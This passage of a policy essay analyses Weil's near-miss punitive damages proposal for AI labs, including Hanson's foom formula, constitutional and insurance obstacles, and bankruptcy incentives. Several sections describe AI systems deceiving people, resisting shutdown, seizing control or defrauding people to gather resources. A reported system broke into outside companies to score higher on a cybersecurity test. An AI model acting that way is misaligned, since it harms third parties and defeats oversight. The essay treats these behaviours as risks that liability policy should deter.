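Trout also objects that courts' ad hoc estimates of these risks would vary so much that a lab might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. Weil is not very worried, because juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and in these trials they would hear experts from both sides. His main answer, again, is that noisy awards are good enough if juries aren't systematically biased.

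That is true of errors that cancel out in dollars, but errors about tiny probabilities may not. Suppose a near miss is certain and the right estimate of the chance of extinction is one in a million. Half of juries say one in 100,000 and half say one in ten million. Both groups are wrong by a factor of ten, but the first would charge the lab $800 billion and the second $8 billion. The average is $404 billion, about five times the correct $80 billion. If the lab can pay only $100 billion, its average payment falls to $54 billion, which is too low. Juries could therefore deter labs too much or too little even if they overestimate the risk as often as they underestimate it.

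The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a way to leave juries less discretion. In *Foom Liability*, a blog post that Weil's paper cites, Hanson considers a scenario called "foom", in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change without its owners noticing, and it kills everyone. Because the scenario requires so many things to go wrong together, Hanson expects many near misses for every complete disaster. He would make owners strictly liable, require insurance, and set total damages by a formula:

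D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, an amount above zero, and F, a number greater than one. The jury would then count how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm, and that count is n:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
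- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Hanson is less worried than many people about AI killing everyone soon. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk of foom is high and cost little if it is low. He later added a comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, who could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

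The drug trial shows how much damages would depend on the count. Suppose M is $100 million, F is 2, and the jury finds that the system acted as an agent, deceived people and had negligent owners. Total damages are $400 million times eight, or $3.2 billion. F would have to be almost 6 for the formula to produce $81 billion. At that value of F, if the jury also found that the system could do a wide range of tasks, damages would rise to about $475 billion.

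Weil calls the eight-condition formula fairly arbitrary. He sees no good reason to weight the conditions equally, and many of them are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide what to do with a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He thinks the conditions would limit discretion only a little and track the risk only loosely, whereas his own formula is meant to track the risk directly. But he concedes that several terms in his formula are very hard to estimate.

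Filan suggested spending a year developing a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula. Weil said this would be very valuable, although he didn't think anyone could write a good rule yet. Experts could present such a rule to juries, but he doubted that judges would require juries to follow it. A legislature could write it into a statute.

### The legal obstacles

#### Malice or recklessness

Weil would award punitive damages even if nobody at the lab had been careless, but current law requires malice or recklessness. He describes recklessness as conduct that even "a normal unreasonable person" would have avoided. He argues that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, because compensatory damages can be too low to deter people whatever their state of mind. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, likewise favors punitive damages when a wrongdoer might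 escape liability, even if the conduct was not egregious.

Courts have not adopted this view. Weil suspects this is partly because many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and it seems wrong to punish a company that took reasonable care. Polinsky and Shavell add that punishing a corporation often hurts its shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault.

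Ramakrishnan thinks that under existing law, a court might well award punitive damages for reckless indifference if a lab knew of a highly significant risk that its model would malfunction and released it anyway. But basing liability on what a lab knew gives labs another reason not to investigate dangers. Weil's standard would reduce this problem by also counting what the lab should have known.

#### The Constitution

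The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids grossly excessive or arbitrary punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), a couple sued their insurer for bad faith and fraud after it refused to settle claims over a fatal car accident. The Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the punitive award, saying that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process.

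Each patient in the drug trial would receive punitive damages of 270 times their compensation, or 2,700 times under the first reading of CT. If courts capped the ratio at nine to one, the lab would pay the 300 patients a total of $2.7 billion, about 3% of N.

The case also involved an argument like Polinsky and Shavell's, as the Utah Supreme Court had relied on testimony that State Farm's secretive practices would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the premises of the Utah decision had nothing to do with whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm. Polinsky joined a brief urging the justices to reverse the award.

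Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance*, a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages. An oil and gas company had brought a baseless claim to cut the royalties it owed, and the lead opinion compared the award with the much larger loss the scheme could have caused. It quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, which is very close to what Weil calls a near miss.

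But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. It also said that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was to the plaintiff. Nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. For each patient, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life worth $10 million amounts to $10. Even if a court counted that patient's possible death at the full $10 million, $270 million would be 27 times that amount.

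Weil thinks a statute might solve part of the constitutional problem. Due process requires fair notice of how severe a penalty might be, and a statute could give that notice. Courts also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, which a legislature could raise. But neither change would resolve the objection in *Philip Morris*, and state legislatures cannot override the Constitution. They might avoid the problem by making labs pay the state for the risk they create, instead of paying punitive damages to plaintiffs. Such a payment would be closer to Trout's fee than to tort damages.

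#### The value of a life

When someone dies, the estate can sue for losses the person suffered before death, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. Close relatives can sue for what they lost because of the death, such as financial support. In almost every state, neither claim covers what the person's life was worth to them. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, nobody would have suffered before death and no relatives would be left to claim support, so the damages would be zero. This would remove $80 billion of the $81 billion in the drug trial example.

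Weil doesn't expect a court to take the rules this far, even if it accepted the rest of his argument. He is more concerned that the rules undervalue deaths in general, since he expects much of the harm from AI to be deaths. States could fix this by adding the value of the person's life to wrongful-death damages, using the same $10 million figure that federal agencies use. He thinks this would be a fairly small reform, but legislatures would have to make it because wrongful-death claims exist only by statute.

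### Whether a legislature would do it

Weil told Filan not to expect courts to follow his advice on punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called "much more prestigious", had not persuaded the courts either. Changing the rule for AI alone would be odd, so judges would probably have to change it for other torts too. He still wants plaintiffs to make the argument, because winning in one state would be valuable and even losing might lead legislators to consider the issue.

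State legislatures can remove the malice or recklessness requirement, because statutes override judge-made law. But when Filan asked how often legislatures make it easier to sue, Weil said they "almost never" do. The laws that created wrongful-death claims are among the few exceptions. He also noted that Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957 and in 2005 protected gun manufacturers from suits over crimes committed with their products. The state legislators he was talking to in 2024 were often afraid to oppose the technology industry.

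Weil hopes AI will become alarming enough for legislators to consider banning or pausing the most powerful models. Making companies pay for the risks they create would then look like the moderate choice, and he wants a proposal ready for that moment. So far, even the ARCH Act leaves out these punitive damages.

The extra damages that Ramakrishnan suggests legislators consider might be easier to enact. A lab that had wrongfully injured someone would owe more than compensation if it had failed to investigate and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. Courts would only have to establish what the lab did, not estimate the chance of extinction. But the extra damages would not necessarily rise with the size of the catastrophe the lab had risked.

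## How liability would change labs' decisions and alignment research

Suppose tests before release suggest that a new model has dangerous capabilities and may be misaligned. Near the end of the AXRP interview, Weil said this is the kind of decision he wants liability to influence. He described four options, from cheapest to most expensive:

- use human feedback to train away the particular failure that the tests found
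- go back to a slightly earlier version of the model and retrain it
- go back further and train the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behavior
- wait for better tools for inspecting models, or for a fundamental advance in alignment theory

Patching the particular failure is very cheap, but Weil thinks it would almost certainly leave the underlying misalignment in place. Suppose the patch costs $1 million and leaves a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction, which is an expected loss of $8 billion at $10 million a life. Waiting six months would cost the lab $4 billion and cut the expected loss to $1 billion. A lab that ignores the risk to everyone else saves almost $4 billion by patching. If it expected to pay for that risk, patching would cost about $8 billion and waiting would cost $5 billion. In this example, the alignment tax is the $4 billion cost of waiting, and the misalignment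 tax is the extra $7 billion in damages the lab should expect if it doesn't wait.

At every lab, some people would rather release a model and others would rather wait. Weil wants to give the cautious an argument that works on colleagues who care only about profit. In 2024 he doubted that good intentions would be enough. People worried about AI risk had founded OpenAI, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that the company had to move fast to avoid a surplus of computing power and was now trying to raise $7 trillion to get more. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and spoken of staying slightly behind the frontier, yet the company had just released Claude 3 and presented it as better than any earlier model.

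Anthropic has since shown more restraint than one would expect from Weil's account. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

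This is close to the most expensive of Weil's four options, and no court or statute required it. But Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, and its competitors have made no matching commitment. When labs slowed down temporarily earlier in the year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei doesn't want to rely on voluntary restraint either, and has called for mandatory testing and for blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

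### Insurance for labs that doubt the risk

A misalignment tax has little effect on a lab whose leaders think their model is harmless. Weil's example was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not believe AI threatened human survival. Under Weil's scheme, a regulator would test the model for dangerous capabilities, estimate the worst harm it could do, and set the amount of liability insurance the lab must carry. The lab could release the model if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. The regulator could also require a policy before the lab trained its next model.

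The lab would then have a reason to reduce the risk whatever its leaders believed. If the required policy is for $10 billion and the underwriter estimates a 1% chance of paying all of it, the premium will be at least $100 million. Convincing the underwriter that the chance is 0.1% would save the lab about $90 million.

Underwriters may not be able to tell the difference. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) compares AI with cybersecurity, where insurers have struggled for two decades. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led them to double or triple many premiums. They assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so customers saved little by improving their security.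 The lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes kept investigation findings off the record, which reduced the customer's liability without making another attack less likely.

Weil could answer that there are only a few frontier labs, so an insurer could inspect each one closely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) develops a version of this idea. Competing insurers tend to underprice risk to win customers, so Trout would have lawmakers encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the labs it covers. It would insure only catastrophic risks, and labs could not meet the insurance requirement by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, doubts that such an insurer would emerge without a carefully designed mandate.

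Even a well-informed insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion could lose the same amount whether a disaster kills 1,000 people or a million, and if everyone died, no one would be left to file a claim. Near-miss damages would give the insurer a reason to care about the larger disasters, but only if its policy covered those damages. States disagree about whether insurance can cover punitive damages like these. Courts in California and New York forbid insurers to pay punitive damages for a policyholder's own misconduct, because the punishment would fall on someone else. Tennessee's supreme court has allowed such coverage since 1964.

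The reason for the ban does not apply well to Weil's damages, because a lab could owe them without having done anything wrong. A legislature that created them could also declare them insurable. Otherwise, in a state like California, the underwriter could ignore the risk of extinction, which a skeptical lab most needs someone else to assess.

Insurers may also decline to write large enough policies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that the market cannot now insure extreme AI catastrophes, because there is no stable record of past losses and a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic and expect AI coverage to grow as cyber insurance did. The American cyber insurance market now collects $16.6 billion a year. That growth is encouraging for ordinary AI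 accidents, but a single $100 billion policy, the size Weil used as an example, could pay out about six times that amount.

Geistfeld (2026) says in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability also makes insurance more expensive. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice puts a user in the hospital, and the user's health insurance would cover the bill. If the lab is strictly liable, its insurer covers the bill too, and the lab raises its prices to pay the premium. Users then pay for two policies that cover the same injury. Geistfeld argues that this could leave users worse off unless strict liability improves safety enough to justify the extra cost.

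Geistfeld's argument may have some influence on courts, since he is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. It is strongest for everyday injuries to paying customers and weaker for harm to people who never bought the product, which is Weil's main concern. It also doesn't apply to punitive damages for a near miss, because health insurance doesn't cover the risk of extinction. The argument is therefore a good reason to limit strict liability to the most dangerous systems, as Weil intends.

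### Catastrophes that give no warning

Courts could award the punitive damages Weil proposes only after a smaller accident, or near miss. He told Filan that there don't need to be many, and ideally there would be none. If a statute made clear what labs would owe, they might work so hard to avoid near misses that no court ever had to award the damages. For this to work, labs must believe that carelessness would probably lead to a near miss. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, because juries vary and some victims never sue. Weil agreed that a few would help.

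Judges cannot create this expectation quickly because they can only announce a rule when a case reaches them. In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil said that if AI advances very fast, labs may make the most important decisions before courts finish the first cases. He considers this a reason for legislatures to act early.

Filan's deeper worry was that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system might still try to seize control too early, while its chances are poor, if it expects further training to change its goals. It might, for example, defraud people online to gather resources before someone shuts it down. Even if one system gives no warning, a very similar one might, so labs would still have a reason to be careful. But Weil conceded that some kinds of catastrophe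 may have no related near misses and would need other policies.

Near misses do happen, which supports part of his reply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an AI system that broke into outside companies on its own to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Like the system in Weil's drug trial, this one pursued a narrow goal by means that nobody had approved, and people noticed. But catching this system is weak evidence that people would catch one that was better at hiding its intentions.

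#### Removing the warnings but not the danger

Weil also worries that a lab might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Patching a model until it passes its tests could have this effect. Weil calls the problem "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for improving it.

Weil designed his formula to prevent this. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that a lab that makes small accidents rarer without reducing the uninsurable risk should expect to pay the same total in punitive damages, because each remaining accident brings a larger award. This holds unless the lab eliminates small accidents entirely.

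The protection fails sooner than that if the lab can't pay the larger award. Suppose the uninsurable risk is valued at $81 billion and the lab can pay at most $100 billion. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the correct award is $810 billion, but the lab expects to pay only $10 billion, a tenth of its limit. If it patches the model so that the chance falls to 1%, the correct award rises to $8.1 trillion, but the lab expects to pay only $1 billion. The patch saves the lab $9 billion in expected damages without reducing the risk of extinction.

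### When the lab cannot pay

Ramakrishnan uses the possibility of bankruptcy to argue for negligence over strict liability. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release its model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Weil had made the same point in Noema. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and so avoid bankruptcy.

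Negligence liability gives developers some reason to be careful, but not always enough. In a second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk, better ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% risk, and the best cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% risk. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two more expensive sets of precautions.

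His figures support only half of this. With basic precautions, the developer pays $10 million and has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. If the better precautions would fully protect it from liability, it saves $10 million by paying for them. But it would not spend $200 million on the best precautions, even if they guaranteed a win in court. The best precautions are still worth the money for society, since they reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $200 million.

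Near-miss damages can do better, depending on how likely a near miss is. Suppose the developer in the first example has $900 billion and the court awards the full expected harm divided by the chance of a near miss. Leaving aside compensatory damages, the result would be:

| Chance of a near miss | Award after the safer release | Award after the riskier release | What the developer expects to pay |
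|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion or $50 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $500 billion | $10 billion or $50 billion |
| 2% | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion | $10 billion or $18 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $5 trillion | $9 billion either way |

Weil's scheme fully restores the incentive when near misses are at least ten times as likely as the disaster. When they are only twice as likely, most of the incentive is lost, and when they are equally likely, all of it is. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore holds against strict liability alone, but once near-miss damages are added, it holds only where near misses are rare.

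#### Gambling for resurrection

A lab that expects a bankrupting award can also become more dangerous before it has to pay. Ramakrishnan describes how a developer awaiting judgment for enormous harm might "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion expects to owe $300 billion. If a hasty release has a 10% chance of earning another $400 billion, the shareholders should want to take that chance, because they will lose everything otherwise. Any new damage would cost them nothing, since the company is already bankrupt.

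Ramakrishnan raises this problem for liability in general, but near-miss damages would make it worse in one respect. Under Weil's proposal, a few hundred injuries could be enough to threaten a large lab with bankruptcy, whereas ordinary damages would do so only after a very large disaster. The lab would still have its staff, computers and most capable models. Damages awarded at the end of a case would come too late to prevent the gamble, though a regulator with power to stop new releases while the case is pending could prevent it.

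#### Making competitors pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a lab can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. States already use a similar system to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it is, so labs would have a reason to reduce their own risk, watch their competitors and give away tools that make models safer.

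If the lab with $900 billion caused $5 trillion of damage and its competitors could pay another $2 trillion, victims would collect $2.9 trillion. The lab responsible would still lose only $900 billion, so any extra pressure on it would have to come from its competitors. They could demand audits or refuse to share their tools, but they would need to see a lot of information that labs normally keep secret.

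The plan also depends on measuring each lab's riskiness. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue. This formula would not reward care, which is the same flaw Weil sees in a tax on model size. An insurer's assessment of each lab's risk would be a better basis if insurers could learn to make one.

Friedman would normally make the other labs pay only after the liable lab had run out of money, because a lab that expected help sooner might take more risks. But he allows exceptions, since bankruptcy could send a lab's staff and technology to a less scrupulous company. A near-miss award that a lab couldn't pay would create the same danger. Legislators could apply Friedman's plan to those awards too, which would raise the maximum a court could collect.

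### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would reduce labs' reluctance to look for dangers but not eliminate it. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they could still use a lab's test results to help prove that the model caused an injury, or to justify punitive damages by showing that the lab knew of the danger.

Strict liability could even encourage labs to take the riskier step of publishing their models for anyone to download. If a lab serves its model over the internet, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in an attack, but if it publishes the model, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Under negligence, a jury might decide that publishing the model was careless, which gives the lab a reason not to do it. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives the lab no such reason.

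Under Weil's proposal, each patient's $1 million claim in the drug trial example could bring another $270 million in damages, so the lab would have a strong incentive to settle quietly before anyone else heard about the deception. Weil's standard also counts what the lab should have known, but that doesn't help if nobody learns that the accident happened.

Reporting laws could help, but the penalties would have to be much larger to influence a lab facing billions of dollars in near-miss damages. California's S.B. 53, which Schwarcz and Wolff prefer to broader liability, requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards. It limits financial penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

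Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and officers personally liable for some catastrophes if their company did not hire independent experts to look for the danger. They would have something to lose even if the company was bankrupt. But he doubts that changes to liability can fully solve the problem, and he wants the law to require labs to investigate, with outsiders checking that they do. Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" would serve the same purpose. Weil can accept such rules, and his scheme seems to need them more than ordinary tort law does.

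### The research Weil asks for

Juries would need an estimate of the uninsurable risk, and Weil wants AI safety researchers to help provide it. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, he would have them estimate the probability that it could do so and the probability that it would if it could. If there is a 1% chance that a model could release a deadly virus and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would if able, the risk is one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from the paths they identify gives a minimum estimate, because they will have missed some.

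An accident can help researchers decide which paths to examine, but it should not change their estimate of how likely those paths seemed at release. Weil also lists broader warning signs, including deception, seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems.

Research on capabilities is the furthest along. Independent organizations test models for dangerous abilities, and Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 statement that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. These results could help a regulator decide how much insurance to require. The break-in during the cybersecurity test is also some evidence of what a model would do, but one incident is not enough to estimate how likely a model is to attempt something much worse, and a model may behave differently when it has a real opportunity.

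Weil's formula also needs the elasticity, which measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when a lab prevents a particular smaller harm. Filan thought this might be the one question that researchers were not already studying for other reasons. To estimate the elasticity, researchers have to test a model both before and after a precaution. Suppose a patch makes a model 80% less likely to deceive patients but only 5% less likely to resist shutdown. If resistance to shutdown were a good proxy for catastrophic risk, the elasticity would be about 0.06, which would suggest that the patch had mostly hidden the problem. Researchers can run such experiments today, but nobody has shown how closely any proxy tracks the risk of extinction.

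The evidence also has to come from people a jury can trust. Many of the leading independent testers used to work at the labs, and Ramakrishnan points out that they depend on the labs' voluntary cooperation for access to models. A tester who expects to testify against a lab may have trouble getting access to its next model.

### If the government owned the labs

Filan asked whether liability would still work if the government nationalized the labs, and Weil thought it probably wouldn't. People can sue the government only when it consents, and he doubted that it would accept large punitive damages for its own AI projects. Even if it did, taxpayers would pay, and governments don't respond to financial losses the way companies do.

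Weil gave a similar answer about nuclear weapons. Filan imagined the Air Force accidentally dropping a bomb on a farm, damaging some crops but not exploding because one of the bomb's six safeguards holds. The farmer could seek damages for the near miss as well as the crops. Weil doubted this would make the military more careful, and said compensation is a better reason for suing the government than deterrence.

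A government might nationalize the labs because it feared the technology, or because it wanted to beat China. Weil said nationalization could lower the risk in some ways, but how much risk to take would depend on elections, officials and military commanders. He wasn't sure whether he would prefer to live in that world.
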